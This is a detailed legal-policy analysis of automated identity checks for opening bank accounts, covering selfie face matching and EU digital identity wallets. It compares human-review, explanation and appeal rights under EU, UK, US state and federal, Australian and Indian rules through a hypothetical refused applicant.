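Each of these steps either passes or fails. A signature can't narrowly fail, as Amira's selfie did when it missed the threshold by a hundredth. The bank has no threshold to set, so it doesn't have to balance refusing genuine customers against admitting impostors. Genuine people can still fail because their credential has expired or they have changed phones. The bank can tell them exactly what went wrong without helping a forger, and it needs no legal ground for face data because it processes none. But an automatic refusal after a failed signature is still a solely automated decision under the GDPR.

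Mayo (2026), in *29. EUDIW hoists a red flag*, objects that verifying credentials does not establish who is presenting them. His main evidence is the unfinished work on payments, which only weakly supports a conclusion about the whole wallet. But AVPA's point about shared PINs applies to the wallet too. A bank worried about this could ask for a selfie and compare it with a portrait from the wallet. It would then again need a score, a threshold and a legal ground for using biometric data.

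### Which countries have one, and when banks must accept it

Member states have until 24 December 2026 to offer a wallet. Only three had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a tracker run by the wallet vendor iGrant.io, also showed three in production on 26 October. It lists Denmark and Italy as live but pending, with the Danish app lacking some of the wallet's functions. Romania has launched an app called ROWallet, according to Liang's *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (2026). Germany's wallet, d-you, is due on 2 January 2027 with around 40 partners, according to Liang's *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’* (2026).

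Gatis Ozols, a senior official in Latvia's digital ministry, said more bluntly in early December that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the Commission was still working on certification requirements, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The counts probably differ because a handful of countries have an app that people can install, but it is doubtful whether any has a complete, certified wallet.

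Banks must accept the wallet by 24 December 2027, a year after the states' deadline. Article 5f of the amended eIDAS Regulation applies to private firms, other than the smallest, that must use strong user authentication, meaning a login with at least two independent proofs such as a phone and a PIN. These firms must accept the wallet if a customer asks to use it. They have 36 months from the date the first implementing acts entered into force, while states have 24. The wording clearly covers logging in, but less clearly covers opening an account. For new customers, the stronger push may come from the CDD standards.

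### The uncertain judgement moves to enrolment

Before an issuer puts a credential into a wallet, it must verify that the credential describes the person holding the phone. An electronic identity at level "high" is enough, but one at level "substantial" requires an additional identity check. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798* (2026) sets the rules for doing this remotely.

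The Regulation adopts ETSI's identity-proofing standard at its upper level, Extended, and tightens it. The software must read the portrait from the document's chip and test the chip's signature or the chip itself. It therefore doesn't have to check a photograph of the document, the step where software performed worst in the US tests, but the liveness check and the face match remain. The chip requirement also excludes people whose document has no chip or whose phone cannot read one. For fully automated checks, the provider must set target rates for false acceptance and false rejection that are no higher than any targets set for checks combining software and staff. The provider must "maintain" these targets, which could mean meeting them or only keeping them in place. The Regulation sets no figure for them.

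Another clause limits the additional check to electronic identities issued without automated face comparison. This could mean that people with other electronic identities need no extra check, or that they cannot use this route. The second meaning is more likely, because otherwise nothing would raise their identity to "high". People who got their electronic identity with a selfie may then have to go to an office to get the wallet.

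Ronny Khan, an adviser at the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, said the December 2025 draft "does not exclude, but rather includes, fully automated methods" (Biometric Update (2025)). The adopted text is consistent with this, since it contains a rule specifically for such methods. Khan added that the rules were for now about upgrading people who already had an electronic identity, and might later be the basis for enrolling people who had none. Amira, who has a passport but no electronic identity, would therefore depend on whatever other procedure her country offers.

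In early 2026, the European Commission consulted on three amendments to other wallet acts, according to its overview page. They do not change the onboarding rules, though the Commission has committed to reviewing those rules as technology develops.

Moving the check to wallet enrolment concentrates its errors on fewer people. Suppose 100,000 genuine people each open five accounts over the years, and selfie checks wrongly refuse 3% every time. If the errors are independent, there are 15,000 refusals spread over about 14,100 people, most of whom are refused once and succeed elsewhere. If 3% are instead wrongly refused at enrolment, 3,000 people have no wallet to show at any of the five firms. The number of lost attempts is still 15,000, but they fall on about a fifth as many people. Real errors are not independent, so selfie checks already concentrate the harm to some extent. One failed enrolment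 is also easier to correct than five refusals, but the person has no wallet until someone corrects it.

The law protects people less at enrolment than at the bank. A public office that issues identity data is not an obliged entity, so the AMLR's requirement of human intervention does not apply to it. If software alone refuses the enrolment, the applicant must rely on Article 22 GDPR and its limits on decisions based on face data. The EDPS (2026) pointed to substantial public interest as a possible ground for processing wallet users' biometric data.

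### Who hears a challenge to a refused wallet?

The EDPS had also asked the Commission to ensure that people receive explanations and remedies when remote enrolment fails, and the Commission adopted the request almost word for word. ETSI's own text allows a notice of failure without an explanation, but a wallet applicant must receive enough information to help solve the problem and, if needed, to contest the decision "against the relevant controller".

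That tells her where to complain first, but the Regulation names no authority that decides if the controller stands by its refusal. The controller will usually be the body that issues the identity data, and the company that compared the faces will often be its processor. Three institutions could then become involved:

- **The data-protection authority** can order the issuer to explain the refusal, correct wrong data or have a person review the case. It probably cannot decide that she is entitled to a wallet.
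- **The wallet supervisor**, which every member state must designate under Article 46a of the eIDAS Regulation, can act against a provider that breaks the rules. Its task is to supervise providers, and the article does not make it an appeal body for individuals.
- **A court** could order the issuer to decide again or to issue the credential. If a public office refused her, this would normally be an administrative court. If a company acts under a state mandate, national law has to settle which court is competent.

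Someone who fails remote enrolment may have to go to the data-protection authority to find out why, and to a court to get the wallet. Few people will do both for an optional app. A member state could avoid this by letting people enrol in person at a passport office if they fail remotely.

### What the bank still decides

A valid credential covers only the identity part of customer due diligence, and sometimes not all of it. The heise online article *EU Commission undermines data protection of digital wallet* lists name, date and place of birth, and nationality as the minimum data set, so the bank may still have to ask for an address and a second nationality, as it did with Marek.

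Sanctions screening continues, but with fewer accidental matches, because a signed record gives an exact name and birth date instead of text read from a blurred photograph. Two people can still share both, so an employee has to tell them apart. The bank also still estimates risk from the purpose of the account, the expected payments and whatever fraud signals it may lawfully use. Because a signature settles identity, these estimates will account for a larger share of automated refusals. They are more like the credit scores in SCHUFA than a face match is, because they predict how someone will behave.

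An employee will still have to take part in the decision, since Article 76(5)(b) AMLR has no exception for applicants with perfect credentials. But the bank will have to change the reasons it gives, because it can no longer tell a wallet user that it could not verify her identity when the signature was valid. Suspicion reports will then be harder to hide, since an applicant who knows that her identity was accepted will look for another explanation.

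### When a firm asks for too much

Signed data are more valuable to a firm than a scan, and an app makes them easy to hand over. A website that only needs to know whether a visitor is an adult might also ask for a full name and portrait. Article 5b of the eIDAS Regulation therefore requires firms to register in a member state, declare which data they will request and why, and ask for nothing else.

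The dispute is about how to enforce this. A registration certificate is a digital document listing the data a firm has registered to request, so the wallet can check the firm's actual request against it. According to heise online, the Commission's drafts in early 2026 allowed but did not require member states to issue these certificates. Thomas Lohninger of epicenter.works, an Austrian digital-rights group, warned that a firm could establish itself in a country without certificates and then ask users anywhere for too much data. Ten organisations, including EDRi and the Chaos Computer Club, called for mandatory certificates in an open letter on 10 March.

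The Commission replied in May. According to epicenter.works's summary, the Commission shared the groups' aims and repeatedly pointed to the duties already in the eIDAS Regulation. Users can help to enforce those duties. The AEPD's *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (I)* describes a dashboard in the wallet that must record each firm and the data exchanged, and let the owner request erasure or report a suspicious request to the data-protection authority. But a report comes after the firm has the data, and most people trying to get into a website will press "agree". The campaigners have the better argument here, because a certificate can reveal an excessive request before any data leaves the phone. The AEPD also found significant gaps in an early version of the wallet's technical framework, which the Commission has since revised.

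Governments also objected. On 6 May, Germany, France, Spain, Poland and others told the Commission that its draft had "fundamental problems", according to minutes reported by Euractiv. The Commission withdrew the proposal. According to epicenter.works, the version that passed on 18 June secured the certificates, although the group had not yet seen the last changes to the text. The Commission adopted the amended registration rules on 15 July as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1730.

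A certificate helps only if the registrar has checked the firm's entry. If a shop registers to request full names and lists "fraud prevention" as the purpose, its certificate will cover the excessive request. The portrait is the most sensitive case, and ten member states opposed making it compulsory. epicenter.works reports a compromise under which states must issue one but may let people opt out.

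### Is the wallet still voluntary at the bank?

Article 5a(15) of the eIDAS Regulation makes using the wallet voluntary, bars firms from disadvantaging people who don't use it, and requires other existing ways of identifying oneself to remain available. AMLA's February draft works against these protections because it makes the remote document check a fallback for when a bank cannot reasonably expect electronic identification. Once every state offers a free wallet, a strict supervisor might say that a bank can always expect it.

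The draft also accepts a national identity card with an electronic function, so it does not strictly require a wallet. That helps Marek, who has such a card, but not people in countries where the wallet will be the only suitable option. For them, the two texts are consistent only if a bank cannot "reasonably" expect a wallet from someone who has chosen not to have one. This is the better reading, since a technical standard cannot remove a right that a regulation grants. AMLA writes in its final report that firms can determine the most effective and proportionate measures, which suggests more room for choice than in February.

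Being formally allowed to decline a wallet means little if the alternative is bad enough. If opening an account takes two minutes with a wallet but two days with a document check because an employee has to call the applicant, the delay is defensible provided the call is necessary and the bank staffs it properly. Charging customers without a wallet a monthly fee clearly disadvantages them, as does closing a working video service and sending them to a distant branch. An online bank that accepted only wallets would breach the rule that other means must remain available.

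Cost will still push banks in that direction. As more customers use wallets, each remaining document check becomes more expensive to provide, and the people who still need one will increasingly be those with old phones, foreign documents or a failed enrolment. Article 5a(15) protects people who do not use the wallet, whatever their reason, including those who were refused one and those who distrust it. The bank's decision table needs a reason code for each of these two cases, and both should lead to the document check or a video call.

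## How do the rules differ outside the European Union?

From July 2027, an EU bank will need to involve an employee before it refuses an applicant. A bank in London, Chicago, Sydney or Mumbai may use the same provider's software under quite different rules. The rules differ on whether a person must take part, whether the firm must tell the applicant why she failed, whether she can contest the result, and who decides how much proof of identity is enough.

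### The United Kingdom's right of challenge

The UK kept the GDPR as its own law, the UK GDPR, after it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that law with Articles 22A to 22D. These came into force on 5 February 2026, according to *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith.

The new text, in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers much the same decisions as before but changes when firms may make them. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. An EU firm needs a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent before software may decide alone, but a UK firm that uses no special-category data can rely on almost any lawful basis,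 including its legitimate interest in preventing fraud. The online marketplace from the earlier comparison can usually rely only on consent in the EU, but it could let software turn away a British seller whose passport has expired without that seller's consent.

In return, Article 22C requires the firm to give people information about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, sees this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The UK has dropped the prohibition that the CJEU found in SCHUFA.

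A UK bank could lawfully review only the refusals that people contest, provided it used no face data in making them. Most wrongly refused people may never ask for a review, so the right to challenge a refusal would not help them.

The 2025 Act also created "recognised legitimate interests", including preventing crime, which a firm can rely on without weighing its own interest against the person's. Article 22B(4) bars firms from relying on them, even in part, for significant decisions made solely by software. A firm that wants software alone to refuse suspected fraudsters must therefore rely on ordinary legitimate interests and weigh the two interests.

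### When the UK decision uses a face

The relaxation does not extend to special-category data such as face templates. Article 22B allows solely automated significant decisions based on such data only if the person has explicitly consented, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* counts 23 public-interest conditions, and a firm must find one that fits.

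The list has a condition for preventing fraud, but it covers data that firms disclose through anti-fraud organisations. A selfie that someone takes for a single bank does not obviously belong there. That leaves consent, which the regulator also thinks is likely to be the most appropriate condition for biometric data, according to ICO's *How do we process biometric data lawfully?*

If a bank relies on consent under UK law, the decision must be based "entirely" on data to which the person has explicitly consented. Read literally, this means an applicant's consent to the face match is not enough if the refusal also draws on a fraud database whose use she never agreed to. The bank would have to obtain consent for every input, or have an employee decide cases that depend on both a face score and other signals. For selfie checks, UK law has therefore stayed fairly close to EU law.

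The definition of meaningful human involvement could still change. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations describing cases that do or do not count. The regulations could specify, for example, whether a clerk who sees only "fail: face mismatch" and refuses every time is meaningfully involved.

The regulator's advice is also changing. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a consultation draft dated 31 March, and the previous version stays available until the ICO finishes the new one. The ICO's short guide, *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, still listed the three old grounds in June 2026, so a firm that read only that page would have followed stricter rules than the law now requires.

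### Certified checkers and an unnamed level

The UK has gone further than the EU in approving particular identity-checking services. According to *Using digital identities with the Money Laundering Regulations*, published on 26 February 2026, an independent assessor certifies a service against the government's trust framework, and the service can then apply to join a public register. Under the guidance, banks and other regulated firms can treat registered services as reliable and independent sources, but uncertified ones "cannot reliably be deemed suitable for identity verification". The firm remains liable for its due diligence whichever service it uses.

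Good Practice Guide 45 provides a scale for how sure an identity service must be, but neither the guidance nor the framework specifies which level is enough. Credas, an identity-verification company, complained that this left firms to interpret the standard themselves (Today's Conveyancer, *Government digital verification guidance must be clearer say legaltech firms*). Mortgage Soup's *Digital ID guidance leaves mortgage firms seeking clarity* describes the same uncertainty among lenders and brokers.

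The government replied on 20 August in a blog post by the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which by then was responsible for the scheme. The post, *How digital verification services can help businesses meet their obligations* (2026), explains that each firm must assess the risk of each customer and choose the level to match. That is consistent with the Money Laundering Regulations, which require as much assurance as a firm needs to manage its risks, but it does not give Credas the number it wanted. One lender can accept a passport photo and selfie that earn medium confidence while another insists on high, and both can comply with the law, so the applicant has no standard to cite.

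Biometric Update's *UK guidance on digital ID for AML compliance answers and raises questions* reports criticism from Richard Oliphant, who contrasts this with the EU, where Article 22(6) AMLR prescribes a level. The contrast is only partly right, because the article sets a level for electronic identification but not for documents. His other objection is stronger. Regulation 28(19) of the Money Laundering Regulations treats certain EU-approved trust services as reliable, and companies such as Docusign, Signicat and Namirial operate in the UK with that status. A bank that uses one without UK certification can rely on the regulation but goes against the guidance. Guidance cannot repeal a regulation, but few compliance officers will want to dispute the point with their supervisor.

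The August post also tells providers to keep the identity result separate from "attributes", such as an address or a sanctions alert. A provider would then have to split a verdict like Data Zoo's, which is a fail whenever a watchlist alert appears. The separation should help applicants, since being wrongly matched to someone on a watchlist could no longer make their genuine passport look doubtful. But firms should not rely on a diagram in the post that describes the additional checks as not covered by the regulations, because Regulation 35 requires them to find out whether a customer is politically exposed.

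Providers have added to the confusion. *How digital verification service providers should describe their certification*, an April 2026 post on the same government blog, warns providers not to say they are "certified for anti-money laundering checks", because the certification scheme has no rules specific to those checks.

The scheme was still small in the autumn. On 23 September, Kantara was the only body accredited to certify services against version 1.0 of the framework (Burt, 2026, *Kantara first accredited to certify UK digital ID providers to framework v1.0*). The first five companies received the official trust mark that month (McConvey, 2026, *UK Trust Mark awarded to first five DVS providers*). Firms also faced tougher enforcement in September, while questions continued about certification and how the scheme fits with the Financial Conduct Authority's rules (Burt, 2026, *UK financial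 services face AML enforcement, certification confusion double-whammy*). In October the banks' trade body, UK Finance, again asked for clearer rules (Liang, 2026, *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification*).

### The United States: reasonable belief

American banks must follow the 2003 customer identification program rule. The bank must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and its procedures must let it form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity. It must verify enough of the information to form that belief within a reasonable time after it opens the account, so a customer can often start using the account before the check is complete.

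The rule does not mention selfies, liveness or error rates. A bank can inspect documents, check the applicant's details against a credit bureau or public database, or do both. It must also have a procedure for people who cannot present an unexpired government photo ID. If the bank uses this flexibility, someone like Selam, the refugee with an unusual residence document, is better off than under ETSI's list of permitted methods. NIST's guidelines limit false rejections, but they apply to government services and do not bind private banks.

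Banks and credit unions in the United States may now also verify customers with signed credentials, in the form of mobile driver's licences issued by the states, according to Kimery (2026), in *Federal regulators say mDLs can be used for bank identity checks*. Banks keep their compliance duties, Anderson Insights warned after the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued guidance on digital credentials (McConvey (2026), in *FinCEN digital credential guidance leaves banks responsible for identity assurance*). Unlike the EU's wallet rules, the guidance permits banks to accept such credentials but does not require them to.

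A second federal rule, on customer due diligence, requires banks to identify the people who own and control the companies they serve. It affects people who open accounts in their own names much less.

In the United States, no general federal law requires a human to take part in a refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to state the specific reasons for refusing credit, but this does not help someone refused an ordinary current account. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies to accounts. A bank that refuses someone because of a consumer report, such as a specialist agency's record of past account misuse, must name the agency. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. A provider that only compares a selfie with a driving licence can argue that it has not issued a consumer report.

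### Do state laws reach identity checks?

**California** comes closest to the GDPR. Its privacy agency has adopted rules on automated decision-making technology, and businesses that already use it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human review takes software outside the rules only if the reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Significant decisions include providing or denying deposit accounts. The business must give notice before use, explain the logic and outcome on request, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. It may withhold trade secrets and details that would help fraudsters, but this does not exempt identity checks from the rules.

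California's rules may do little for an applicant refused by a bank. They rest on the California Consumer Privacy Act, which excludes personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and that includes most of what people give a bank to open an account. The rules do cover suspending and terminating independent contractors, so they could help a courier locked out by a delivery platform after a failed selfie, as Manjang was by Uber in England.

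**Colorado** passed a broader law on artificial intelligence in 2024. As first enacted, it excluded anti-fraud technology from the high-risk class unless the technology made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. The exclusion covered only technology that "does not use facial recognition". A silent check of phone numbers might have qualified, but a selfie match that determined who could open an account would not have. Legislators later postponed the law and began rewriting it, so the 2024 wording is not a reliable guide to what firms must do now.

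**Illinois** regulates face data instead of the automated decision. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for fixed damages without proving a financial loss. Illinois also exempts financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

In the EU, anti-money-laundering law will give a refused bank applicant more rights than a refused marketplace seller, whereas in California and Illinois a seller or courier may have rights that a bank applicant lacks.

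### Australia: describe it in the policy

From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 requires organisations to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty covers decisions that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests, if a computer program uses personal information to make them or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making them.

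Australia's law also covers software that does something "substantially and directly related" to making a decision, so a firm cannot avoid the rule by having an employee take the final step. If software returns "declined" and an employee closes the application, the firm's privacy policy still has to cover it. On this point, Australia's law is wider than Article 22 GDPR.

Much less detail is required. The policy must list the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone and the kinds they contribute to. "We use identity documents and facial images to decide whether to open accounts" would meet much of this requirement. The firm does not have to disclose the threshold, the error rate or the reason for an individual refusal, and the Act creates no right to a human review.

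Australia's anti-money-laundering law requires firms to establish a customer's identity on "reasonable grounds", which leaves the choice of method and threshold largely to them. If a firm tries and fails to verify a customer through a credit reporting body, it must notify the customer in writing, name that body and offer another way to verify their identity. A person refused by a selfie check needs almost exactly the same protection, but the rule covers only checks made through credit reporting bodies.

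### India: the bank's own official

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) gives banks much less discretion. Its main route for opening a full account remotely is the video-based customer identification process. A trained bank official holds a live video call with the applicant, who must be in India, and the system records the applicant's location. The official varies the questions to prevent the use of a prepared recording, checks the identity data and takes a photograph. Software must test for spoofing and compare faces, but the bank remains responsible for identifying the customer. The customer can use the account only after a separate audit of the call.

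The RBI also bars banks from outsourcing the decision on whether a customer meets the know-your-customer rules. This ban goes further than Article 18 AMLR because it covers the finding on identity itself.

In India, people can open an account without a call by using a one-time code linked to Aadhaar, the national identity number. The Reserve Bank of India caps the balance and the yearly deposits, and the bank must normally identify the customer fully within a year. A mistake by the software then does less harm, because an impostor gets only a limited account and a genuine customer can use one while waiting for full identification.

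In August 2025, after the Supreme Court's judgment in Pragya Prasun's case, the RBI added that a bank must not reject an application "without application of mind", that the officer concerned must record the reasons, and that liveness checks must not exclude people with special needs. An officer who simply passes on the software's "declined" has not applied her mind in any ordinary sense. But the rule does not expressly entitle the applicant to read the recorded reasons. India's new data-protection act adds little. Under rules published in November 2025, its main duties begin in May 2027. They include keeping data accurate where it will be used to make a decision about someone, but the act gives no right to an explanation of an automated decision.

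India's approach is expensive, because every full account takes an official's time and an auditor's.

### Amira's refusal in five places

Suppose Amira lives in each of these places in turn and applies to a bank there. Her dark selfie narrowly fails the face match again, and the bank refuses her.

| Where | Must a person take part? | Must the bank tell her why? | Can she contest it? | Who sets the standard of proof? |
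|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, from July 2027 | Yes, before the refusal | Yes | Yes | The AMLR and CDD standards, with the bank choosing thresholds |
| United Kingdom | Only if she asks | It must give information about the decision | Yes | The bank, on the government's scale of confidence |
| United States | No | Only for credit or if it used a consumer report | She can dispute errors in the report | The bank, under "reasonable belief" |
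| Australia | No | Only in general terms, in its privacy policy | No specific right | The bank, on "reasonable grounds" |
| India, by video | Yes, throughout | It must record the reasons | Through complaints procedures | The central bank, in detail |

In London, if software alone refused Amira, the bank must let her explain that her kitchen was dark and ask for a person to compare the pictures. She can also ask for the information the bank holds about her, which should include the score. It is less certain how much more the bank must explain, because Article 22C uses the word "information" and UK courts do not have to follow the CJEU's judgment in Dun & Bradstreet. If the bank ignores her, she can use the complaints procedure that data-protection law has required since June 2026, or go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which also takes complaints from potential customers. She could also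 ask which legal ground allowed software to refuse her on a face match, since it is doubtful that her consent was valid if the bank offered no other way to verify her identity.

In Chicago she should ask whether the bank used a consumer report. If it did, she can find out which agency supplied it and correct any error. If the bank refused her because of the selfie alone, she can ask to verify her identity another way. The bank's procedures may well allow this, but the identification rule gives her no personal right to it. Her quickest remedy is probably to apply to a different bank.

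The Sydney bank must let her see the personal information it holds about her, subject to exceptions, and she can ask it to correct anything inaccurate. The bank will also disclose, in a new entry in its privacy policy, that it uses software to assess applicants.

In Mumbai, only the official on the call could have refused Amira. She can complain to the bank and then to the RBI's ombudsman, and ask for the recorded reasons, though she may not get them. She is also the least likely to need these remedies, because the official can see that the picture is dark and ask her to turn on a light.
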